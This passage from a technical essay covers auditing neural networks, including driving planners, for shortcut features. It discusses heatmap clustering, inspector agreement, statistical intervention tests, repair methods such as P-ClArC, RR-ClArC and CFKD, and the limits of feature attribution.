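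The automatic methods almost never produced usable labels, and only DBSCAN occasionally came close. Delzer and Bender suspect that the algorithms cannot handle such unequal groups. Boundaries drawn by hand were far more reliable. In one class of symmetric Squares, for example, the hand-drawn boundaries matched the true groups almost perfectly, while three of the four automatic methods did badly.

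### How good were the labels?

The table gives Delzer and Bender's labelling results. Each cell shows how many images they assigned to a group and, in brackets, the share of those labels that were right. From left to right, the true group sizes are 490, 10, 10 and 490 in the symmetric versions, 250, 250, 490 and 10 in the asymmetric ones, and 401, 125, 114 and 660 in Follicles. A dash means they could not get usable labels.

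| Dataset | First class, no confounder | First class, confounder | Second class, no confounder | Second class, confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 490 (100%) | 10 (100%) | 11 (81.8%) | 489 (99.8%) |
| Squares, asymmetric | 248 (99.2%) | 252 (98.4%) | 491 (99.8%) | 9 (100%) |
| Smiling, symmetric | 470 (99.1%) | 30 (20.0%) | 12 (58.3%) | 488 (99.4%) |
| Smiling, asymmetric | – | – | – | – |
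| Blond, symmetric | – | – | – | – |
| Blond, asymmetric | – | – | – | – |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | – | – | 11 (72.7%) | 489 (99.6%) |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 195 (71.3%) | 299 (64.5%) | 489 (99.8%) | 11 (81.8%) |
| Follicles | 434 (87.3%) | 92 (76.1%) | 145 (63.4%) | 629 (96.5%) |

In the symmetric Smiling dataset, ten unsmiling faces had a bold watermark. The researchers assigned 30 faces to this group, but only six (20%) belonged there. They missed four faces and wrongly included 24. A repair method that used these labels to learn what the watermark looks like would learn mostly from faces with a faint watermark.

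The percentages for the large groups make the result look better than it is. About 964 of the 1,000 labels were right. Someone who ignored the heatmaps and labelled every smiling face "bold" and every unsmiling face "faint" would have got 980 right, without finding any member of either minority group.

The method worked consistently only on the Squares dataset. In the symmetric version, the researchers found 19 of the 20 minority images and wrongly included two others. Squares also has the simplest confounder, since the brightness of the background affects most of the picture.

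Unequal group sizes do not explain all the errors. In the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, the researchers found nine of the ten images in the minority group. But in the other class, where the two groups had 250 images each, about a third of the labels were wrong. The colour cast was often subtle, and more examples of it did not help enough. (The Follicles figures need some caution. The study's labelling results give a true size of 660 for the group of large growing follicles, but its description of the dataset counts only 459.)

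The result on the asymmetric Smiling dataset should worry an auditor most. The model's worst-group accuracy was 1%, so it depended heavily on the watermark, but the maps gave no usable clusters. A person reading the maps can therefore miss a shortcut that a model relies on almost completely.

### Clusters around the wrong feature

Some maps showed clear clusters, but around something else. A few Camelyon17 images had a black bar across part of the picture, and in the symmetric version all of these happened to show healthy tissue. The images clustered by the bar, which was more conspicuous than the colour cast. The CelebA Blond images often clustered by background colour instead of gender.

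Delzer and Bender count these as failures because they were looking for a particular confounder, but an auditor might find them useful. If a black bar occurs only in healthy tissue, a model can use it as a shortcut, and somebody should test whether it does. They could not determine this because they had no labels for the bars or the backgrounds. Their table therefore measures how well a person can recover one chosen confounder, and probably understates how often the clusters reveal something real.

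The choice of layer had the largest effect on the labels. For Squares, the sixth layer clearly separated bright backgrounds from dark ones, while the twelfth, just before the output, broke the large group into fragments. For the other datasets, the last or second-to-last layer before the output usually worked best. This fits the idea that early layers generally respond to simple properties such as brightness and late ones to complex patterns. But an auditor can only use this to choose a layer if they already know how complex the shortcut is.

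UMAP usually separated the groups more sharply than t-SNE, but it tended to split the large group into several pieces, which a person who doesn't know how many strategies to expect could mistake for separate strategies. On the t-SNE maps, the images often ran smoothly from one value of the confounder to the other, with no obvious boundary. Delzer and Bender found it most reliable to look at several maps together.

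Heatmaps of CelebA faces that made sense to a person often led to useless clusters, while less readable heatmaps for Squares led to excellent ones. Cluster quality seems to depend on whether the scores are similar within a group and different between groups. An auditor who picks the LRP rule with the most attractive heatmaps may therefore make the clustering worse.

Delzer and Bender knew which confounder they were looking for, so they could recognise a good map and keep adjusting the settings when a map wasn't good. They doubt that someone without this knowledge would have reached the same results. They also list the subjectivity of drawing boundaries by hand among the limits of their study. The successful rows of the table are therefore closer to a best case than to what an auditor should expect when the shortcut is unknown.

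### From small classifiers to driving models

These networks differ greatly from a driving model. They learned from about a thousand small images, chose between two classes, and had one known confounder each. A driving model processes video from several cameras and outputs the positions of objects or a path. It may also use several shortcuts at once.

Some of the differences favour the auditor of a driving model. Ten images may be too few and too varied to form a cluster, but 2% of a million driving images is 20,000. A carmaker also records the time, place, weather and speed for each image, which can help a person work out what the images in a cluster have in common. Other differences make the work harder. Frames from the same drive look alike, so they may cluster for that reason alone, much as the images with the black bar did.

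The error rates in the table are therefore a poor guide to how many mistakes an auditor of a driving model would make. The sensitivity to layers and settings is more likely to carry over, because a larger network has more layers to choose from and the auditor still doesn't know in advance which one represents the shortcut most clearly.

### Would two people give a cluster the same name?

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) provides direct evidence on agreement between inspectors, though from a related task. The researchers trained a network to detect objects in everyday photographs. They then used Domino and PlaneSpot, two programs that group a model's errors as HUDD and SAFE do, to produce 40 groups of images on which the network did badly. For comparison, they added 20 random selections of errors. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 20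 images from each of 12 groups and described the kind of image on which they thought the model failed.

Three students saw each group. All three gave equivalent descriptions, such as "broccoli on pizza", for ten (25%) of the 40 groups from the two programs. For 12 groups (30%), they gave three different descriptions. A single inspector's name for a cluster is therefore weak evidence, although a team could treat the differing descriptions as possibilities to test.

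Johnson and colleagues also checked whether the descriptions were correct. For each one, they searched for up to 40 images that matched it and measured the model's accuracy on them. They called a description correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points below the average for that object. They found enough images to test 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the group | Descriptions that were correct |
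|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Surprisingly, descriptions that fitted more of the images were no more likely to be correct. Among descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% for all descriptions of groups from the two programs.

This can happen because the programs select errors. Suppose a detector misses 30% of stop signs, both in snow and elsewhere. It will miss about 300 of the signs in 1,000 snowy photographs, and a program can easily put twenty of those misses into one group. A person who sees twenty missed signs in the snow will naturally blame the snow, even though the detector does no worse there. Some of the students asked to see other images from the dataset, which would have revealed the mistake. Johnson and colleagues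 suggest showing people counterexamples, such as snowy signs that the detector found.

SpRAy groups correct decisions as well as errors, so it is less prone to this mistake. Heatmaps also narrow down the possible names by showing where the evidence was. The students had no heatmaps and were not experts on the images. People inspecting heatmap clusters might well agree more often, but the study gives no reason to assume so.

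A company could measure this with its own staff. Attaoui and colleagues designed a suitable questionnaire when they developed SAFE. Each participant saw five images from one failure cluster, ten from another and 15 from a third, and was asked what the images in each cluster had in common. The researchers used only models that sort images into classes, because the known labels let them determine the reason for a failure objectively. The same approach would show how many images an inspector needs to see to get most answers right.

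### How much work is it?

An auditor who examines 20 classes and tries three layers, four combinations of settings and two projections has 20 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 480 maps to look at, which takes 16 hours at two minutes each. If the auditor then finds three clusters per class that deserve a closer look, those 60 clusters take another four hours at four minutes each. This rate is based on the study by Johnson and colleagues, in which students needed between 30 and 55 minutes for 12 groups, including the instructions, or roughly three to five minutes per group.

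Clustering saves only about a day's work in this example, compared with the 28 hours needed to read 10,000 heatmaps one at a time. But reading a million heatmaps would take almost 2,800 hours, well over a year of full-time work, while clustering would still leave only 480 to read. *Spectral Relevance Analysis*, from Fraunhofer HHI, a German institute that helped develop the method, also recommends it as a way to avoid the tiring work of compiling thousands of single explanations. The paper warns of investigator bias too, because methods that measure the effect of features chosen in advance can only confirm or reject what somebody already expected.

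Clustering reduces this bias, since the auditor doesn't have to guess the shortcut before looking. But some bias remains because the auditor still decides which map to trust and which dots to mark as a cluster.

An auditor could save more time by inspecting only the classes with a high separability score $\tau$, but the score again proved unreliable in a recent test. Anders and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each class, they trained models to distinguish it from one other class, after adding a two-by-two-pixel grey box to the top left corner of half its training images. They then tested the models on images with the box on the other class instead. All of these models did worse than models trained without the box, which confirms that they had learned the shortcut, but $\tau$ rose considerably for only some of them.

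### Letting a program name the clusters

Naming is easiest to automate for simulated images. A program can turn the simulator settings that vary little within a cluster into a rule, such as "head turned more than 40 degrees, light from the left". An engineer can then use the rule to generate more images of the same kind. But the rule can only use what the simulator records. If a cluster forms because teeth are visible, as in two of HUDD's clusters, and the simulator has no setting for teeth, the program will either find no rule or pick a setting that happens to correlate with visible teeth.

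For real photographs, a vision-language model can write a caption for the whole cluster. Johnson and colleagues noted in 2023 that such descriptions were often nonsensical, but the models have improved so much since then that this is probably no longer the main problem. The harder problem is choosing among many true descriptions. A caption such as "horses in a field" could be correct for every image in the tag cluster and still leave out the tag, which is the only thing that mattered. Giving the model the heatmaps and some images from outside the cluster should help, for the same reasons that it helps a person.

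Other tools label the units inside a network instead of groups of images. SemanticLens, for example, uses a model trained on pictures and text to find concepts that match the images a unit responds to most strongly. An auditor can then search a large network for units that match a word such as "watermark". But a label that fits those images may not fit others that the unit responds to more weakly, and the auditor still has to think of the word or recognise it in a list.

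Labels can each be accurate and still hide a fault, as recent work on language models shows. In *DECODE* (2026), experts reviewed automatic explanations of internal features that respond to particular words. One feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford". Another responded only to "state", and its automatic explanation correctly identified that word. An expert had to compare the two features to see that the first covered everything beginning with "sta" except "state", which is an arbitrary division. A driving model could divide its features just as arbitrarily, for instance with one for all large vehicles except yellow ones, and an auditor who checked each label separately would not notice.

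The explanations also influenced how the experts worked. One expert read the machine's suggestions before looking at the examples. For one feature the suggestion was "missing", so the expert searched the examples for that idea, found few matches, and marked the explanation as needing revision. The expert caught this error, but a person who starts from a suggested name may stop at the first few images that fit it. Inspectors can avoid this by writing down their own name for a cluster before seeing the machine's.

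*ProbeLLM* (2026) goes further and automates most of the process for language models. It searches for questions that a model gets wrong, clusters the failures and writes a description of each cluster. Five annotators still had to check the results. They judged whether the test questions and their answers were sound, whether the automatic grading was right, and whether the descriptions were correct and useful. They also took an intruder test, in which they tried to spot the one example in each cluster that did not belong.

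An intruder test is an easy way to check whether a cluster is coherent, and a carmaker could use it on clusters of road scenes. Twenty images of missed stop signs in the snow would easily pass, because a sunny street would stand out among them. But in the study by Johnson and colleagues, how well a description fit its images was almost unrelated to whether the description was correct.

AI agents could do much of the remaining work, such as producing the 480 maps, opening every cluster and proposing several names for each. A developer can test them by planting shortcuts in training data, as Anders and colleagues did with the grey box, and counting how many the agents name correctly. Human inspectors should take the same test, without being told about the shortcuts beforehand.

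## Testing a suspected shortcut and repairing the model

An auditor may name a cluster "crossing stripes" and judge that stripes are not a valid basis for detecting pedestrians, but the name is still only a hypothesis about the model. The heatmaps may be too coarse to separate the stripes from the feet of pedestrians standing on them, or the pedestrians in the cluster may share something else, such as a camera angle that makes them easy to see.

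To test whether a model relies on a suspected feature, an auditor edits that feature, keeps the rest of the image fixed, and compares the model's decisions on the original and edited images. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this with a few pictures, including a horse photograph from which they removed the source tag. To measure how often a feature changes the decision, an auditor needs many more pairs of images and a way to tell an effect from chance.

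### A paired test on 200 pedestrians

In this invented example, an auditor randomly picks photographs of 200 different pedestrians on marked crossings. She makes a copy of each photograph with plain tarmac painted over the stripes. The detector finds 192 of the pedestrians in the originals and 162 in the copies.

| | Detected without stripes | Missed without stripes |
|---|---|---|
| **Detected with stripes** | 158 | 34 |
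| **Missed with stripes** | 4 | 4 |

The evidence for an effect comes from the 38 pedestrians for whom the decision changed. If the edit made no difference on average, changes in either direction would be equally likely, so about 19 pedestrians would fall on each side. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one. With $b$ pedestrians detected only with stripes and $c$ detected only without them,

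$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(34-4)^2}{38} \approx 23.7$$

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only one time in twenty. The exact probability of a split at least as uneven as 34 to 4, in either direction, is about 6 in 10 million, the same as for 38 tosses of a fair coin.

This result makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect matters more for safety. Detection fell from 96% to 81%, a drop of 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 21 points. The detector found 158 people both with and without the stripes, so it relies on them only partly, but it missed almost five times as many people when the stripes were absent.

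The calculation treats the pedestrians as independent, so 200 video frames of one person would not do.

### Was it the stripes or the editing?

Painting over the stripes may leave a blur or an odd texture around the pedestrian's feet, which may be why the detector missed people. To check, the auditor can paint over an equally large patch of ordinary tarmac in the same photographs. If the detector also loses about 30 pedestrians after this edit, the editing is probably the cause.

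She can also reverse the edit by adding stripes under pedestrians who crossed elsewhere. A detector that relies on stripes should then find more people, whereas damage from editing should make it find fewer. Adding stripes to empty roads would show whether they cause false alarms. Photographs of people away from crossings provide a further check without any traces of editing, although they differ from the crossing photographs in other ways too.

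Manalu and colleagues took similar care when removing objects from driving scenes. Five people rated the output of three editing programs on a five-point scale. The best averaged 4.61, probably because it also removed shadows and reflections, and the others averaged 3.65 and 3.40. The researchers then discarded edits that left a clue, such as the red glow of an erased vehicle's tail lights. But a network can react to traces that people don't notice, so an edit that looks perfect to them still needs a control.

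Generated video can also change more than the tester intended. Developers use "world models", which generate a continuation of a driving scene, to predict what would have happened if the car had acted differently. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) points out that these models receive the events before the action but not the recording of what followed. They therefore generate a future that could generally follow the new action, rather than the one that would have followed in that particular episode. A pedestrian who stepped off the kerb in the recording might stay on it in the generated video, so the pedestrian's behaviour would change along with the car's action.

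The auditor should also write down the expected result before the test. Chembu and colleagues sort objects into categories that help with this. An object is "active" if its absence over the previous two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading. A "dormant" object, such as a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, could become active through a single physically possible change within half a second. Other visible objects are "distractors". If removing a distractor changes the planned path, the planner may be using a shortcut. If removing an active object changes nothing, the planner may be ignoring it. Assigning the categories takes human work. A language model drafted the scene descriptions for their benchmark, and reviewers had to correct 46% of them.

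### Braking because the brake light is on

Imitation learning, which trains a model to copy recorded human driving, can produce a shortcut characteristic of driving models. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with a car whose camera also sees the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because braking lasts for many frames, the light predicts it well, and a network that brakes whenever the light is on makes few errors on the recordings, including those held back for testing. On the road, the light stays off until the network itself brakes, so the network may never start braking for a pedestrian. Covering the dashboard improves the driving, even though it gives the network less information.

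They reproduced the effect in video games by printing the player's previous action on the screen. In Pong, a network given this number predicted an expert's moves in held-out recordings better than one without it, but played worse. They also cited a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game GTA V. A model given the car's past positions matched held-out driving better than one without them, but when it drove, it covered about half the distance and had almost twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied widely.

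Their remedy uses interventions to find out which inputs matter. They train one network that works with any subset of its inputs switched off. They then either have it drive with different subsets switched off and compare the results, or ask an expert what to do in the situations where its decisions vary most between subsets. An expert would brake for the pedestrian whether the light was on or off, which rules out the light as a cause.

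The problem is still unsolved. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes two common forms in driving. In the inertia problem, a model that receives its speed as input learns that a stopped car stays stopped. In the copycat problem, a model that receives past observations learns to repeat its last action. Each form has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works on another. The general remedy is to keep asking an expert for the right action while the model drives, which is expensive. Some researchers instead blame the unfamiliar situations that a model's own errors lead it into. Whichever explanation is right, a verifier has to test the model while it is driving, because the fault may not appear in tests on recordings of human drivers.

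### Giving a planner the wrong speed

Two recent studies tested how far planners depend on the car's reported speed by changing that number and leaving the camera images alone. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested VAD, a widely used end-to-end planner, and the team's redesign, AdaptiveAD. AdaptiveAD plans once from a scene representation built without the car's motion and once with the motion included, then combines the two plans.

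| Speed given to the planner | VAD, path error | AdaptiveAD, path error | VAD, simulator score | AdaptiveAD, simulator score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True speed | 0.61 m | 0.47 m | 44.35 | 49.47 |
| Half | 3.05 m | 2.41 m | 41.22 | 45.81 |
| One and a half times | 3.22 m | 2.74 m | 22.78 | 29.88 |
| Zero | 5.54 m | 4.08 m | 14.63 | 19.91 |
| 100 m/s | 14.93 m | 5.06 m | 6.14 | 9.42 |

The path error is the average distance between the planner's path and the human driver's path in a recording. The simulator score comes from Bench2Drive, in which the planner drives the car, and higher is better.

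The redesign reduced the errors, but the planner still depended on the speed reading. With the speed set to zero, the path error grew about ninefold in both planners. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with a different repair, which estimates the effect of features that tend to occur together and subtracts it during training. Setting the speed to zero again raised the error about ninefold, from 0.74 to 6.94 metres in a small version of VAD and from 0.54 to 4.80 metres in the repaired planner. The repairs helped far more against the absurd reading of 100 metres per second (360 km/h) than against plausible errors.

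These tests show dependence on speed, but not all of that dependence is a shortcut. A car's speed largely determines where it can be a second later, so a good planner's path should change when the speed input is set to zero. That input is also unrealistic, since the cameras still show a moving car. Path error can also exaggerate the consequences. Halving the reported speed multiplied VAD's path error by five but lowered its simulator score by only about 7%.

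A more direct test would keep the speed correct and add a stopped vehicle to the lane. A planner that mainly continues its current motion would keep driving. Standard driving metrics are a poor substitute for such tests because, as *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) argues, they cannot distinguish causal reasoning from shortcuts.

### Repairing the data or its weights

Once an intervention has confirmed a shortcut, the most obvious repair is to collect the missing examples. For the stripe detector, these are pedestrians away from crossings and crossings without pedestrians. Deleting the images that contain the shortcut is usually worse. Anders and colleagues point out that this discards everything useful in those images, which is especially harmful when data are scarce.

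If new images are hard to get, developers can make better use of the few exceptions they have. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) assumes that the network has already learned to recognise people but gives the stripes too much weight in its final layer. Developers assemble a small set with the same number of images from each group and retrain only that layer. The smallest group limits the size of the set, so eight images of pedestrians without stripes would allow only 32 images across four groups.

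Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) retrains the whole network and replaces the average error with the error of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$. In practice, the training algorithm gradually gives more weight to groups with high errors. Group DRO needs strong limits on the size of the network's parameters to keep the network from memorising the few exceptions.

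### Removing the stripes inside the network

P-ClArC, which Anders and colleagues introduced, changes the network's internal numbers rather than the images. At a chosen layer, the network represents each image as a list of numbers $a$. Developers look for the direction $v$ in which $a$ shifts when stripes are present. One good estimate is the average $a$ for images with stripes minus the average for images without, scaled to length 1. All these images must come from the same class, such as "pedestrian", because otherwise $v$ would also reflect the presence of people.

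A new layer then sets the amount of "stripes" in every image to the same value:

$$h(a) = (I - vv^\top)\,a + vv^\top z = a + (v^\top z - v^\top a)\,v$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $z$ is the average list for images without stripes. Suppose $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and an image has $a = (4, 2)$. Its stripe content is $v^\top a = 0.6 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 2 = 4$. If the average stripe content of images without stripes is 1, the layer subtracts $3v$ and passes on $(2.2, -0.4)$, whose stripe content is 1. Later layers can no longer use differences along this direction.

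The repair works only if the network represents stripes along roughly one direction, separate from the direction for people. If the two overlap, removing the stripe direction also damages the representation of people. The layer also affects how the network processes every image and every class. If detection and planning share the network's early layers, the repair could stop the planner from slowing down at crossings.

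RR-ClArC, by Dreyer and colleagues, instead retrains the network with a penalty for sensitivity to the stripes:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \big(\nabla_a [m \cdot f(a)] \cdot v\big)^2$$

The first term is the usual classification error. The gradient in the second term measures how the outputs of the remaining layers, $f(a)$, respond to a small change in $a$, and its product with $v$ gives the response to slightly more stripes. The weights $m$ select the classes to correct, so developers can apply the penalty to "pedestrian" but not to "crossing". $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

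Anders and colleagues warn that changing the training objective does not generally guarantee that a model uses its inputs properly, because researchers have altered models' explanations at will without changing their predictions. A small gradient also shows only that the output is insensitive to small changes. The output could barely vary around each training image and still change sharply when the stripes disappear entirely, so the original intervention is still necessary after this repair.

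### Training on counterfactuals that a teacher has judged

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) creates the missing examples. A generator makes a counterfactual version of each image, and a teacher judges it. For example, if the generator erases the stripes under a pedestrian and the detector no longer reports anyone, the teacher labels the new image "pedestrian" because the person is still there. CFKD then adds the image to the training set as an example of a pedestrian without stripes. If the generator erases the person instead, the detector is right to change its answer, and the program discards the image.

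CFKD does not need labels for the stripes, and in earlier work by Bender and colleagues it helped even when the training data contained no exceptions. But somebody has to judge the counterfactual images. Delzer and Bender generated four per training and validation image, or about 4,000 for most of their datasets. A person who took five seconds to judge each one would need about five and a half hours. At the same rate, a million driving images with four counterfactuals each would take about 5,600 hours, so a carmaker would have to use a sample.

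The experiment replaced the person with a second model trained on a version of the data without the shortcut. A developer with such data could train the product on it directly, so the experiment shows what CFKD can achieve with a reliable teacher but doesn't test how well it works with a tired or uncertain person.

### What the repairs achieved

Delzer and Bender applied all five methods to the small two-class networks they had trained to use shortcuts. The table shows average group accuracy on separate test images, which is the unweighted average of the accuracies on the four groups. Guessing would score 50%. The label-based methods (all except CFKD) had the true confounder labels.

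| Dataset | Before repair | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 86.6% | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
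| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |

CFKD had the best average in six of the nine cases. The comparison probably favours CFKD, because Bender helped to develop it and its teacher had learned from balanced data that the other methods were not given. DFR was at a disadvantage because Delzer and Bender reused training images for it, whereas its developers recommend images held back from training. The networks already classified most of the reused images perfectly, which left almost no error to learn from. DFR did much better on Follicles, where it had 93 images per group instead of eight. Delzer and Bender repaired only one network per dataset, so differences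 of a point or two mean little.

Even the best repairs often left a serious fault. On symmetric Smiling, CFKD raised worst-group accuracy from 7.3% to 51.2%, which is about as good as guessing. On asymmetric Camelyon17, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender examined the generated tissue images but could not find the reason, partly because judging such images takes specialist knowledge, which a human teacher would also need.

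They repeated the label-based repairs with labels from their manual cluster analysis (SpRAy labels), for the five datasets where they considered those labels usable.

| Dataset | Before repair | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 86.8% | 76.1% | 64.2% | 52.1% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 90.4% | 76.2% | 76.8% | 68.8% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 57.0% | 64.6% | 59.6% | 54.0% |
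| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.8% | 76.5% | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 68.8% | 78.3% | 73.5% | 76.1% |

Most results were worse than with true labels, and RR-ClArC left the Follicles network less accurate than before. Average accuracy can also rise while accuracy for one group falls. On asymmetric Camelyon17, all four methods raised the average slightly, but three of them lowered worst-group accuracy, while DFR raised it from 42.1% to 57.5%.

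Some results were better with the less accurate labels. On symmetric Squares, where the two sets of labels were almost identical, RR-ClArC scored 86.8% with one set and 79.6% with the other. Label errors can hardly explain this seven-point gap. A more likely cause is how Delzer and Bender chose among versions of each repair.

### Choosing a repair on two images

Most of these methods have settings, such as which layer to change, and developers try many combinations. Delzer and Bender kept the version with the highest average group accuracy on the validation images. In every dataset except Follicles, each minority group had only two validation images, so a version could score only 0%, 50% or 100% on that group. Getting one more of these images right raised the average over the four groups by 12.5 points.

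Suppose a repaired model still misses 70% of a minority group and is scored on only two images from that group. It has a 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% chance of getting both right. The settings for P-ClArC allowed up to 156 combinations (13 layers, two classes, two ways to find the direction and three ways to condense the numbers). If all 156 versions were this bad, about 14 would score 100% on the group, on average. A version that was right 80% of the time would have a 36% chance of missing at least one of the two images, and could then score lower than those 14.

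Something similar happened on asymmetric Blond, where P-ClArC scored best on the validation images when it changed layer 1, but on the test images when it changed layer 6. On symmetric Smiling with SpRAy labels, the chosen version of RR-ClArC scored 57.0%, while the version ranked twelfth on the validation images would have done about as well as the best version with true labels. The repair had worked despite the bad labels, but selection on the validation images chose a worse version.

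A developer needs about 250 independent images from that group to estimate an accuracy of about 80% to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. Someone with only ten exceptions should try few settings and treat the best one's validation score as a rough guide. CFKD avoided this problem by using the teacher's judgments to choose a version, but this means the choice also depends on the teacher.

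### Checking the repaired model

Rechecking the repaired model requires new test images, with enough from every group. HUDD's retraining study lacked new test images. For the stripe detector, the test set should include a few hundred pedestrians away from crossings and a few hundred empty crossings, all from streets that did not appear in training. The developer should report accuracy for each group and compare it with the old model's, to check whether the repair has reduced accuracy on a group that the old model handled well.

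The auditor should also repeat the original intervention on new photographs. Suppose the repaired detector finds 190 of 200 pedestrians with stripes and 186 without. Seven are found only with stripes and three only without. An exact McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.34, so chance could easily explain the difference, but this does not prove that the shortcut has gone. The 95% confidence interval for the loss in detection rate when the stripes are removed runs from about −1 to 5 percentage points, so the detector might still miss an extra one in twenty people. The requirement should state the largest acceptable loss beforehand, and the test should be large enough to rule out a greater one.

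Finally, the auditor has to look for new shortcuts. A detector that can no longer use stripes may rely on dropped kerbs or traffic lights instead, which also tend to appear near pedestrians at crossings. The intervention on stripes would not reveal this, because the kerbs and lights stay in both copies of the photograph. The auditor has to compute new heatmaps, cluster them and inspect the clusters. Counts from the road also have to start again, as they did after Waymo's software remedy for school buses.

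## What an explanation-based audit can and cannot establish

Suppose an auditor finds that a pedestrian detector relies on crossing stripes, the developer repairs it, and a second audit finds no new problems. The developer might then make any of five claims about the detector, and the audits support some of them much better than others.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What the audit contributes |
|---|---|---|
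| The model uses this shortcut on these inputs | An intervention on those inputs | Can establish it |
| It uses no other shortcut | A search that would have found any other | Some support, mainly for common and visible shortcuts |
| It will behave well on unseen inputs | Tests in new conditions, or proofs that cover a range of inputs | Reasons to expect particular failures |
| It fails less often than a stated rate | A count of failures in a representative sample | Can refute it but not establish it |
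| The whole vehicle is safe | Evidence on every part and on how the parts work together | Evidence on one part |

### The model uses this shortcut on these inputs

If a detector misses people when an auditor paints over the road stripes in photographs, but not when the auditor paints over plain tarmac, the stripes affected its decisions on those photographs. This holds even if the heatmap that prompted the test was misleading. The result applies only to the photographs tested and others like them, so a test on daylight images doesn't establish what the detector does at night.

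Auditors can screen suspicious cues before testing them with edited inputs. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a way to do this for text classifiers. It takes training examples in which a cue points to the wrong answer, and checks whether the model gives that answer more often on them than on examples without the cue. For the stripe detector, this means comparing false alarms on empty crossings with false alarms on empty roads. Only cues that pass this screening are then tested with edited inputs.

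A heatmap is much weaker evidence without an intervention. Two hypothetical detectors illustrate this. Let $a$ be 1 if a person is visible and 0 otherwise, and let $b$ be the same for stripes. The first detector reports a pedestrian only when both are visible, so its output is $ab$. The second reports a pedestrian when at least one is visible, so its output is $a + b - ab$.

| Detector | Output: both | Output: person only | Output: stripes only | Heatmap score: person | Heatmap score: stripes |
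|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Needs either | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The heatmap scores come from Integrated Gradients for an image with a person on stripes, with an empty road as the reference image. On the path between the two images, $a$ and $b$ both rise from 0 to 1. The gradient for stripes rises from 0 to 1 in one detector and falls from 1 to 0 in the other, so it averages 0.5 in both. The heatmaps are identical, but erasing the stripes makes one detector miss the person and has no effect on the other. (Only the reverse edit, adding stripes to an empty road, would expose the detector that needs either.)

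Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their main theorem covers explanation methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output for the image and the average output for the reference data. It is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features.

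The theorem concerns someone who wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves within a certain range of its present value. It assumes that the feature can vary continuously and that some of the reference data lie outside this range. It also assumes that the model could behave in any of the ways under consideration inside the range and follow straight-line segments outside it, which neural networks of reasonable size can do. Then any rule for choosing between two possible behaviours from the scores alone satisfies

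$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of ruling it out when it is absent. Each is given for the model where that chance is lowest. Deciding by coin toss also gives a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 1.

For a model with a single feature $x$, completeness fixes the feature's score at $f(x) - f(\text{reference})$, whatever the function does near $x$. With $x = 1$ and a reference of 0, the function $x^2 - x$ gets a score of 0, although its output is rising at $x = 1$. The function $\min(2x, 1)$ gets a score of 1, although small changes around $x = 1$ do not affect its output.

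The scores might be more reliable on real networks than in the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tried to infer from the scores whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods such as the plain gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image tests treated single pixels as features, whereas an auditor asks about whole regions such as a crossing, so these tests are a poor measure of how often an auditor would be wrong about stripes.

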